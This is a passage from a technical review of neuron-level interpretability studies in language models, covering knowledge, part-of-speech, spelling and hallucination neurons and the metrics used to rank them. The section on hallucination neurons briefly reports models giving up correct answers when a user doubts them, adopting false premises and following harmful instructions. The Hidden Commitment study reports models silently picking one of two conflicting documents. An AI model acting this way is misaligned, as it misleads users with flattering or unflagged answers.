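| Differentiators: lower wrong candidates | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists: respond to paragraph and clause boundaries | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |

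The core neurons supply over half of the output but barely affect perplexity. Zeroing neuron 2123 alone changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, so Balogh treats that neuron as an indicator of what the layer is doing, not a cause of it.

Four of the 20 neurons are also among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied: 2123 and 2910 in the core, and 584 and 2378 among the differentiators. This overlap suggests a different reading of part of the table. One would expect neurons that write mainly into the null space to have a large output but little effect on the loss. A list of the words such neurons promote ranks very small differences, so "push toward function words" may describe only a minor part of what they do.

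The average of 0.2% also combines opposite effects. Zeroing the core raises perplexity by 2.4% where few consensus neurons fire, but lowers it by 0.4% where most of them fire.

Balogh also measured how the whole MLP block changes the probability of the correct token. The block raises it by 0.187 on average when none of the seven consensus neurons fires, and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven fire, which happens on 38% of tokens. He concludes that the block is counterproductive on those tokens and that skipping it could save computation. But the block improved accuracy on the same tokens, moving the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place only 3,530 times.

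### How the choice of metric changes the ranking

Average probability can also fall while the training loss improves, and this will often happen with a layer that makes predictions less confident. If the probability of the correct token drops from 0.9 to 0.8 at one position and rises from 0.001 to 0.01 at another, the average probability falls by about 0.05. The average loss also falls, by about 1.1, because the logarithm gives far more weight to the second change.

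The same problem affects comparisons between neurons. Suppose that three tokens have logits of 2, 1.9 and 0.5. One neuron multiplies all the logits by 0.6, and another adds 0.2 to the second:

| Change in | Multiply all by 0.6 | Add 0.2 to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | −0.044 | −0.040 |
| Logit difference, first minus second | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Entropy | +0.079 | −0.014 |
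| Top token | same | different |

The two neurons are about equally important measured by probability, but the second matters five times as much by logit difference, and only the second changes the top token. On a prompt with logits of 4, 2 and 0.5, the first neuron instead has the larger effect on the logit difference, changing it by 0.8, while the second still changes it by 0.2.

An entropy neuron scales every logit difference by the same factor, so on confident predictions it can look like a neuron that favours one token. Repeating the ablation with the normalisation scale frozen distinguishes the two. Counting changes in the top token is less sensitive to rescaling, but when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the logits can swap them and counts as much as a large one.

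A neuron's measured importance also depends on whether the study keeps the sign of each change in loss. Stolfo and colleagues averaged absolute changes, so a hedging neuron looks important because it raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others. Balogh used perplexity, which averages signed changes, so much of the same neuron's effect cancels out.

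## Integrated gradients for facts and parts of speech

Researchers often use an attribution method to select a list of neurons short enough to test by intervention. The best-known early study to do this with integrated gradients looked for the neurons behind single facts, and studies since then have applied the same formula to parts of speech and spelling. "Late" again refers to layer depth.

### Knowledge neurons

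In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer with 3,072 neurons per layer. BERT fills in a blank instead of predicting the next token, so a typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ____". They measured the neurons at the position of the blank.

If $P(v)$ is the probability of the correct answer when neuron $u$ has the value $v$, and $\bar n_u$ is the neuron's actual value, its score is

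$$\mathrm{Attr}_u = \bar n_u \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar n_u)}{\partial n_u}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar n_u}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\,\bar n_u\big)}{\partial n_u}, \qquad m = 20 .$$

This is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and the sum on the right is the 20-step approximation that a computer evaluates.

A neuron could score high on one prompt because it handles the prompt's wording or grammar. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in about nine ways. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then kept only those selected for most of the prompts. They started with a threshold of 70% of prompts and adjusted it for each type of fact until the average number of neurons was between two and five.

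On 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The small number depends partly on the adjustable threshold, so it is not evidence that BERT needs only four neurons for a fact. The neurons were fairly specific. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, while two facts of different types shared 0.09.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons selected by activation alone lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3%. Gradients therefore identified more influential neurons than activation did. The neurons selected by gradients contribute to the answer, but most of its probability remains without them. The changes are relative, so zeroing these neurons would typically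 lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36.

### What the score measures when one neuron moves

By completeness, the attributions add up to the whole change in the score between the baseline and the actual values. When only one neuron moves, it receives all of that change:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_u = P(\bar n_u) - P(0).$$

If only one neuron's activation varies from zero to its original value, the exact integral of the gradient equals the fall in the answer's probability when a researcher sets that neuron to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The integral therefore adds no information to a single ablation.

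For example, suppose a neuron's value $n$ is 2 and the answer's probability is $\sigma(1.5\,n - 1)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid used in the GRU's gates. The probability is 0.881 with the neuron active and 0.269 with it set to zero, so the ablation effect and the exact attribution are both 0.612. The 20-step sum gives 0.605, and a 10-step sum 0.597. Multiplying the gradient at the actual value by the activation gives only 0.315, because the probability is already flattening out there.

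Taken literally, the formula is also slower than ablation because it needs 20 gradients per neuron, while ablation needs one run. BERT-base has 36,864 neurons, so nine prompts would take about 6.6 million gradient evaluations. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact. That time is plausible only if they scaled all the neurons in a layer together and read every neuron's gradient from the same backward pass, which would reduce the total to 2,160 evaluations.

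Scaling all the neurons in a layer together makes the method fast, but it changes what the score means. The attributions in a layer add up to the effect of removing all its neurons at once, and a single neuron's score no longer equals its ablation effect. This can be an advantage. In the earlier OR example, the two neurons would each get 0.5 instead of 0 if they were in the same layer, though both would still get 0 if they were in different layers.

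Later work changed other parts of the formula. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) scales a neuron's weight instead of its activation, and computes attributions for the model's largest logit instead of the answer's probability. A neuron that raises every logit equally could score highly on this measure without changing any probability. A public reimplementation of the original method, *knowledge neurons*, handles answers of several tokens in GPT models by averaging the attributions for each token. A neuron that matters for only one token of a three-token answer would get a third of its score for that token.

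### When a plain gradient is enough

If the answer's probability changed linearly as a neuron's activation went from zero to its actual value, the gradient would be the same at every step. Multiplying one gradient by the activation would then give the ablation effect, and integration would be unnecessary.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested how linearly the probability of the correct answer to a factual prompt changes with a neuron's activation. They shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2. They counted a neuron as linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 in absolute value for shifts of up to 2. By this standard, 92% to 97% of neurons were linear in two BERT models and four Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, but only 65% were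 in Qwen2.5-7B. The correlation weakened for larger shifts but stayed strong over the whole range. Increasing the activation raised the probability for about half of the neurons and lowered it for the other half.

Some of this linearity arises because most neurons barely affect the answer, and any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough change. Zhao and colleagues propose this explanation, but they also checked the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each prompt, and 94% of those were linear in Llama2-7B.

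A high correlation between activation and probability doesn't guarantee that the gradient at the actual value estimates the total effect well. In the $\sigma(1.5\,n - 1)$ example, the correlation is about 0.995 for activations between 0 and 2, well above the cutoff, yet the plain gradient gave about half of the ablation effect.

Zhao and colleagues also compared each neuron's measured slope with several estimates of it. The sizes of the plain gradients matched the measured slopes well, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the signs often did not. They therefore multiplied the gradient by the sign of the activation:

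| Model | Linear neurons | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Sign-corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92% | −0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Llama2-7B | 97% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

(The last three columns are correlations with the measured slope.)

The sign correction is puzzling because, for small shifts, the slope should equal the gradient, including its sign. The experiment may have moved negative activations in the opposite direction, so that a positive "shift" always meant a larger absolute value. This would also help explain why integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient, since an integrated gradients score is the activation times an average gradient and so includes the activation's sign. The score also includes the activation's size, which a slope does not, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to integrated gradients.

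Multiplying a single gradient by the activation is probably good enough for a first ranking of many neurons with small effects, and it is much faster. On Llama2-7B, integrated gradients took 19.3 seconds on average, and the sign-corrected gradient took 0.16. Integration matters more for the few neurons that change the probability a lot, especially when the model gives its answer a probability near 1.

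Predictions also get worse when many neurons are shifted at once. Zhao and colleagues added up the predicted effects of up to 4,096 neurons, each shifted by up to 0.5. The correlation with the actual change fell as they included more neurons but stayed at 0.7 or higher.

### Part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, used integrated gradients to look for neurons in Llama-3-8B that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They cut sentences from the British National Corpus into partial sentences and used GPT-4o-mini to write ten completions of each. They kept a partial sentence only if the next word had the same part of speech in all ten completions and in the original. This filter gives each example a clear label but restricts the study to contexts where grammar strongly constrains the next word.

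The final data had 2,000 examples for nouns, 2,000 for verbs, 500 for adjectives and 300 for adverbs. The researchers used half to select neurons, as follows:

1. Score the neurons in all 32 layers with a 10-step sum, and for each example keep the top 5% in each layer, or about 700 neurons.
2. For each layer and part of speech, keep the 100 neurons that appear most often in these lists.
3. Keep a neuron only if its appearances are distributed across the four categories differently from the data as a whole.

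The third step uses a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts $O_i$ with expected counts $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i} .$$

Suppose a neuron appears in the top 5% for 240 examples. If category made no difference, about 100 of these would be nouns, 100 verbs, 25 adjectives and 15 adverbs. If the actual counts are 130, 70, 25 and 15, then $\chi^2 = 9 + 9 = 18$. The cutoff for significance at the 5% level is about 7.8, so the neuron stays.

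The test kept 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the model's total. The number per layer ranged from 84 in layer 31 to 231 in layer 24. The first step takes the same percentage of neurons from every layer, which guarantees candidates throughout the model, so the presence of "grammar neurons" in all 32 layers is not very informative.

A Llama neuron's value is the product of its up-projection value and its gate's output. Saki Norouzi and colleagues attributed the model's output to the up-projection value because an earlier study had reported better results with it than with the gate's output. But the choice makes no difference in this formula. Scaling either factor to zero while holding the other fixed scales the product in the same way, so both factors get the same score as the neuron itself. Any difference in results must come from another part of the procedure.

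### What the part-of-speech classifier learned

The researchers then trained a support vector machine for each layer on 80% of the other half of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. Accuracy averaged 84% across layers, rising from 73% in the first five to 92% in the last five. It was 91% in the last layer. Always answering "noun" would be right about 42% of the time. Linear and nonlinear versions did about equally well.

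Saki Norouzi and colleagues conclude that the activation patterns of these neurons predict the next word's part of speech. However, the classifier's inputs were yes-or-no flags for whether each selected neuron was in the top 5% by attribution on that example, not the activations themselves. Computing an attribution requires choosing an output to attribute, here the model's predicted word or its category. Information about the correct label therefore enters the classifier's inputs through the gradient.

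The problem is greatest in the last layer, where a neuron's attribution depends mostly on its activation and on the dot product of its output weights with the predicted word's unembedding column. If nouns have similar unembedding columns, the same neurons will tend to rank highly for nouns, even if their activations carry little information about the category. Training the classifier on the activations would avoid this problem.

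The claim that 97 last-layer neurons are enough for 91% accuracy is uncertain, because the published accuracies in nearly every layer are identical to two decimals before and after the chi-squared test, for both the training and the test data. The test cut the last layer from 202 neurons to 97, so one would expect at least some of the figures to change. The same classifier's results may have been entered twice.

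### Ablating the part-of-speech neurons

Saki Norouzi and colleagues ran a causal test that does not depend on the classifier. They disabled all 5,228 neurons at once on 200 examples per category and counted how often the part of speech of the model's predicted word changed. As a control, they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer.

| Original part of speech | Changed, selected neurons | Changed, random neurons |
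|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The selected neurons are much more important than random ones. But every selected neuron first had to rank among the top 5% for many examples, so disabling them should damage predictions of any kind. A better control would be the neurons that also ranked highly but failed the chi-squared test. If disabling those changed the part of speech just as often, the effect would have little to do with grammar.

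The test also disabled the neurons for all four categories together, in every layer. One could instead disable only the noun neurons and check whether performance drops more on nouns than on verbs, or disable only those in the last few layers. Without such tests, we can't tell which layers produce the effect or whether any group of neurons controls one part of speech.

### Spelling neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, studied a task with more precise outputs. The model is given a few examples of words spelled out with spaces between the letters, and then must spell a new one. Llama3-8B spelled 94% of the test words correctly. Each word was a single token, so the input did not show its letters, and the model had to retrieve them from what it had learned about the token.

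They computed the 20-step score for each letter on 1,000 words. They called a neuron a knowledge neuron for a letter position, such as the third, if its score was in the top 1% for at least 75% of the words. They ranked all the neurons together, which the part-of-speech study did not do, so the depth of the selected neurons is informative. In all four models they tested, these neurons clustered in the middle layers and again near the end. Neurons for the first letter were more common in the middle layers, and neurons for later letters were more common near the end.

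The 75% rule excludes neurons that promote only one letter, such as "k", because the third letter differs from word to word and such a neuron could not rank highly for three quarters of the words. The selected neurons are more likely to do something that every word requires, such as finding the word to be spelled or favouring single letters over longer tokens. When Hiraoka and Inui instead looked for neurons associated with each letter of the alphabet, they found them mainly in the near-final layers.

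They then ablated the top 100 neurons for each letter position in Llama3-8B. Accuracy fell modestly when they removed the neurons for the first or second letter, and substantially more when they removed those for the third or a later letter. Comparing the positions gives some idea of which neurons matter most, but without ablating a matching set of random neurons, it is hard to say how much of the damage is specific to spelling.

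### Value neurons and query neurons

A neuron can have a high attribution because it promotes the answer directly or because it activates other neurons that do. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) calls the first kind *value neurons* and the second *query neurons*. This resembles the distinction between outputting and triggering neurons in the GRU, but across layers instead of time steps.

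To find value neurons, they compared the answer's log probability with and without the neuron's output:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(u) = \log p(t \mid x + n_u w_u) - \log p(t \mid x).$$

Here $t$ is the answer and $x$ is the residual stream just before the MLP block adds its output. They obtained both probabilities by applying the unembedding matrix at that layer, as in the logit lens, so the score excludes the effects of later layers. To find query neurons, they took the dot product of an earlier unit's output with the input weights of a value neuron. A large product means the earlier unit raises the value neuron's activation.

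The depth at which value neurons appear depends on the score used to rank them. Suppose a neuron in a middle layer raises an answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, and a later one raises it from 0.2 to 0.4. The later neuron raises the probability more, but the earlier one raises the log probability more, by 2.3 compared with 0.7. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, ranking by probability found neurons only in layers 23 to 31, while ranking by log probability found them in layers 17 to 31.

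Yu and Ananiadou tested the rankings on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each question cut the correct answer's average probability from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B, and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 Large. Zeroing the ten with the largest activations raised it slightly, to 22.9% and 8.6%, so activation alone was a poor guide to which neurons mattered, as in BERT.

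They also applied the method to single coordinates inside attention heads, each of which has its own output direction. Zeroing the top 100 MLP neurons and the top 200 attention coordinates reduced the answer's probability by more than 99% in both models, compared with 0.14% for the same number chosen at random. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the early layers reduced the probability by 95%, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons.

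From these rankings, they describe a path through the model in which query neurons in early and middle MLP blocks activate attention coordinates in middle and later layers, which then activate value neurons in later MLP blocks. The number of neurons that act only as query neurons begins to fall about 60% of the way through the layers. The attention coordinates often play both roles, promoting the answer directly and activating later neurons.

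The evidence that query neurons matter is strong, but the ablations do not show how they affect the answer. A thousand early neurons could do so through many routes, and removing them may damage the model's representation of the question. Path patching from the query neurons to the chosen value neurons would test the proposed link more directly.

Unlike most query neurons, value neurons usually have clear token lists. One value neuron in layer 29 of GPT-2 Large promotes country names, including Chile, Finland and Ireland. It would help with many questions about countries, so other units must supply information about which country is correct.

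Integrated gradients can find both value and query neurons because it reflects a neuron's total effect. This may be why the spelling neurons appear in two clusters. Those in the middle layers could be query neurons that help retrieve the letters, and those near the end could be value neurons that promote them. However, Hiraoka and Inui did not separate direct from indirect effects.

### Do knowledge neurons store knowledge?

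Dai and colleagues proposed that MLP neurons store facts as well as affecting the model's answers. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim ambitious. Earlier research had found neurons that respond to shallow patterns in the input, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a". Saying that a neuron stores the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital is a much stronger claim than saying that it responds to such a pattern.

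The original study's best evidence that the Dublin neurons respond to more than names comes from text the researchers collected from the web. Among sentences containing both "Ireland" and "Dublin", the two that activated the neurons most described Dublin as the capital, with average activations of 6.36 and 5.77. The two with the lowest activations, 1.27 and −0.30, mentioned both places without calling Dublin the capital. The neurons therefore seem to respond to the relation between the two places. However, these are only a few examples, and a neuron that responds to the word "capital" could produce the same pattern.

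Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output weights. They subtracted the old answer's embedding and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But adding a word's embedding to the output weights of almost any active neuron near the end of the model should promote that word. Random neurons are a weak control because many are barely active on the prompt. Editing equally active neurons with low attributions would show whether high attribution matters beyond activity.

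To erase a whole type of fact, the researchers set the output weights of 20 neurons to zero. The effects were fairly specific. Erasing the neurons for places of birth raised perplexity on those facts by 107% and on other facts by 1%. For places of work, the increases were 141% and 10%. In the public reimplementation, suppressing a fact's neurons affected unrelated facts slightly more than in the original study.

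A neuron with a specific effect may still help the model produce both correct facts and stereotypes, and the attribution score does not separate the two. *GKnow* (2026) used the same 20-step formula to study gender in language models. Many of the 100 highest-scoring neurons for prompts where a word's meaning determines the gender were also among the top 100 for prompts where only a stereotype suggests it.

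The most direct challenge comes from Balogh, who applied the method to 20 factual prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt were among the 27 he had already assigned general roles, about 40 times as many as expected by chance. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons route information instead of storing it, and that integrated gradients does not distinguish influence from storage.

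The distinction between influence and storage is sound, but Balogh's experiment differs in important ways from the original by Dai and colleagues. They searched all of BERT's layers, kept only neurons shared by several phrasings of one fact, and found almost no overlap between facts of different types. Balogh ranked neurons within one layer on one phrasing. Without the filter across phrasings, his ranking will include neurons that matter for every prompt. One of his recurring neurons, 2910, is an entropy neuron, and removing such a neuron often makes the model more confident in whatever it was going to predict.

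The rise of 8 points is also hard to reconcile with the formula. If a neuron has a high positive score along its own path, zeroing it must lower the answer's probability by that amount. The probability could still rise if the 20 neurons interact strongly, if the calculation moved the whole layer together, or if the ranking used absolute values and so included neurons that suppress the answer. Ablating the neurons one at a time and comparing each effect with its score would narrow down the cause.

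Balogh argues that the facts reach the last layer through attention. Yu and Ananiadou's results partly support this. In Llama-7B, an attention block contributed most to the answer for languages, capitals, countries and months, but an MLP block contributed most for colours and numbers.

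## Neurons chosen by a classifier

A classifier ranks neurons by how well their activations predict a label, whereas integrated gradients ranks them by their influence on a score the model computes. The researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the activations, trains a classifier to predict a property of the output, such as whether an answer is wrong, and keeps the neurons the classifier relies on. The GRU study began its search this way. As in that study, only a separate intervention can show whether the selected neurons affect the output. In this section, "late" refers to layer depth, but the token at which the researcher reads the activations also matters.

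### Sparse logistic regression

The usual classifier is a logistic regression. If $x$ holds one number per neuron for a given response, the classifier computes

$$P(y=1\mid x) = \sigma(\theta\cdot x),$$

and training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i) + \lambda\sum_j |\theta_j| .$$

The first term measures how badly the classifier predicts the labels. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds $\lambda$ times the absolute value of each weight. This penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the prediction error at a rate faster than $\lambda$. As a result, only a few neurons have non-zero weights. A penalty on the squared weights (L2) would leave nearly every neuron with a small weight, because it is almost flat near zero.

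Some penalty is necessary because there are far more neurons than examples. Without one, a linear classifier with all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B as inputs and only a few thousand examples could fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones.

But the short list can be somewhat arbitrary, because a neuron that an L1 classifier leaves out may be just as informative as one it keeps. Suppose two neurons have nearly identical activations and their weights must add up to 2. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 1, so tiny differences in the data determine which neuron is selected. An L2 penalty favours the even split, because $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ while $2^2 = 4$.

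### Hallucination neurons

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations in six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and kept 1,000 examples where all ten answers were correct and 1,000 where all ten were wrong. This excludes questions that a model got right or wrong only by chance.

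They measured each neuron's share of its MLP block's output with a ratio called CETT. It divides the length of the vector that the neuron adds by the length of the whole block's output at that token:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_u = \frac{|n_u|\,\|w_u\|}{\big\|\sum_v n_v w_v\big\|} .$$

This ratio depends on the neuron's output weights as well as its activation. But it doesn't measure direction, so an entropy neuron can have a large ratio without favouring any token. The ratio can also change while the neuron's output stays the same. If a neuron adds a vector of length 2 and the block's output has length 10, the ratio is 0.2. If the other neurons cancel each other more on the next input and the block's output shrinks to length 5, the ratio rises to 0.4.

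GPT-4o marked the tokens that contain the factual answer, such as a name. The researchers then averaged each neuron's CETT over those tokens and, separately, over all the others. Errors are usually in the name or date, not in words like "The answer is", so a single average over the whole response would dilute the difference.

Averaging separately also provides useful negative examples. Only the answer tokens of wrong responses get the positive label. The answer tokens of correct responses and the other tokens of all responses get the negative one. A neuron that responds to any factual answer, or that is active throughout a response, is therefore of little use to the classifier. (One formula in the paper gives the positive label to correct answers, but this contradicts the text and is presumably a misprint.)

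Gao and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and chose the one that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included TriviaQA performance to avoid selecting neurons that the model needs for other purposes. Finally, they kept only neurons with positive weights, meaning that a larger share for the neuron predicts a wrong answer.

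| Model | Neurons kept per 100,000 | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
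| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

(The last three columns give accuracy in percent, with the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons in brackets. Guessing would score 50%.)

In Llama-3.1-8B, two in 100,000 neurons is about nine. Surprisingly, so few can predict wrong trivia answers with 70% accuracy, although the same classifier did worse than guessing on questions about invented entities. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative predictor, the probability the model gave to its answer. If that predicts errors equally well, the neurons may just reflect the model's confidence.

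### Scaling the hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect behaviour by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured four kinds of what they call over-compliance: answering questions with false premises, adopting false information from the prompt, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and following harmful instructions.

Compliance generally rose with the factor. Each increase of 1 in the factor raised compliance by an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the whole range. The rise was not always steady; as the factor increased, Gemma-3-4B gave up correct answers more often at first, then less often.

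Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons cause over-compliance and that hallucination is one form of it, because a model that invents an answer is satisfying the user's request at the expense of the truth. This is plausible, but they don't report what happens when random neurons are scaled the same way, so some of the effect may be general disruption. They also tested behaviour other than what the classifier predicts. A more direct test would check whether suppressing the neurons makes wrong answers less frequent. Their TriviaQA results could not settle this, because they had already used performance under suppression to choose $\lambda$.

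Two later studies ran this more direct test and found very little effect. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, selected neurons separately for six domains, including law, science and computer code. They then tested three models on 200 new questions per domain. Zeroing the neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling their activations changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points. They conclude that the neurons indicate hallucination but are too few to control it.

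Even the predictions depended on the domain. Vaddi and Vaddi measured them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average over five models was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same domain and 0.563 when they didn't. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually gave correct answers higher scores than wrong ones.

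The choice of tasks may explain part of this. In the code task, for example, the model judges whether a program is vulnerable, and a wrong answer is not an invented fact. If a model outputs "vulnerable" too often, a classifier can predict errors just by detecting that answer, but detecting it would be useless in any other domain.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found a small effect in Gemma-3-4B. Zeroing nine selected "hallucination neurons" lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about 1 point of the 2.4-point drop is specific to the selected neurons. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues also kept neurons with negative weights, which may explain why accuracy fell rather than rose. Neither later study repeated the over-compliance tests, so the original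 effect on that behaviour may still be real.

### Ranking by suppression and by information gain

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared a predictive ranking of units with a causal one in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*. They gave five Qwen and Gemma models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. The models only had to copy the answer from the prompt. The units, which the paper calls neurons, are single coordinates of attention heads' outputs, not MLP neurons.

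The researchers used ablation, patching and a specificity check to narrow each model's heads to between one and nine. They then ranked the coordinates within those heads in two ways. For the causal ranking, they zeroed one coordinate at every token and measured the drop in the log probability of the answer's first token.

The predictive ranking uses information gain and involves no intervention. The researchers sorted each coordinate's values at the last token into eight bins of equal size. They then measured how much the bin $b$ reveals about the label $Y$, which is whether the prompt asks about a record or is an ordinary arithmetic question:

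$$\mathrm{IG} = H(Y) - \sum_b P(b)\,H(Y\mid b) .$$

$H$ is entropy in bits. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, $H(Y)$ is 1. If each bin contains only one kind, the gain is 1 bit. If each bin is a 75–25 mixture, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the gain is 0.19 bits.

| Model | Heads kept | Top coordinates in the two rankings | One coordinate | One coordinate, new data | All kept heads, new data |
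|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | identical | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | same head | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | same head | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | same head | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

(The last three columns give the AUROC of classifiers that detect whether a prompt asks for an address from a record. "One coordinate" is the top one by suppression.)

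The two rankings put the same coordinate first in only one of the five models. In three others, the two top coordinates belonged to the same head, but in one of those three, Qwen3-8B, this was inevitable because only one head was left.

Near-ties in information gain could explain some of the disagreement, because record questions and arithmetic questions are so different that many coordinates may come close to the maximum. The suppression effects may also have been tiny. In the three models where the rankings agree only on the head, replacing the last-token output of all the kept heads at once lowered the answer's log probability by less than 0.001. But zeroing a coordinate at every token is a different intervention and could have a larger effect.

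On new prompts from the original source, classifiers that used all the kept heads had an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. Classifiers that used only the top coordinate by suppression reached at least 0.969 in four of the five models. On records from a different source, the single-coordinate classifiers fell below 0.5 in three models, while the classifiers that used the heads stayed at 0.971 or higher. Kadir and colleagues also trained a classifier on the top coordinate by information gain but don't report its score, so we can't tell which ranking finds the better predictor.

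In one case, the study also found that units affect an output the classifier misses. The researchers added another field to the record, its time-to-live, which sets how long other computers may store the address. In Gemma-4-E4B, the classifier flagged none of 200 questions about this field. But when the researchers patched the same heads' outputs into a prompt that asked something else, the log probability of the correct time-to-live rose by 2.54, compared with 0.09 for random heads.

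### When the preference appears and when the signal appears

A unit can also predict an output because the model formed a preference in an earlier layer. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave models a question and two documents with conflicting answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year of Irish independence. The models often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers, a sparse classifier trained on CETT values selected about 156 neurons that predict, with an AUROC of 0.900, which document the answer will follow. Most of these neurons are in layers 11 to 14.

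Assefa and Cho used the logit lens on 30 questions to compare the first tokens of the two possible answers after each layer. A preference for one of them appeared at a median layer of 4.5, while the signal from the selected neurons appeared at layer 11. They conclude that this signal reflects an existing commitment and is not where the preference starts.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Most of the selected neurons are in layer 11 or later, so their signal could hardly have appeared much earlier. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, because it skips the changes that later layers would normally make to the residual stream.

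A signal that appears after the preference forms can still help the preference reach the output. Assefa and Cho calculated the difference between the average residual streams for the two choices at layer 13. Adding this direction to the stream while the model was answering raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%. Subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%, and a random direction barely changed it. The selected neurons' outputs tend to point along this direction, so they probably contribute to it. But subtracting or scaling the sparse signal had little effect on behaviour, so the neurons found by the classifier seem to be only a small part of what determines the choice.

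Even last-layer neurons that are useful to a classifier need not determine the next token. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used an L1 penalty to select neurons that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. These neurons are spread over many layers, with a high concentration in the last. However, the scores of classifiers trained to judge grammaticality correlated at only 0.07 to 0.40 with the log probabilities the models gave the sentences. Much of what the classifiers detect is therefore not simply the sentence's probability under the model.

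### Leakage through token position

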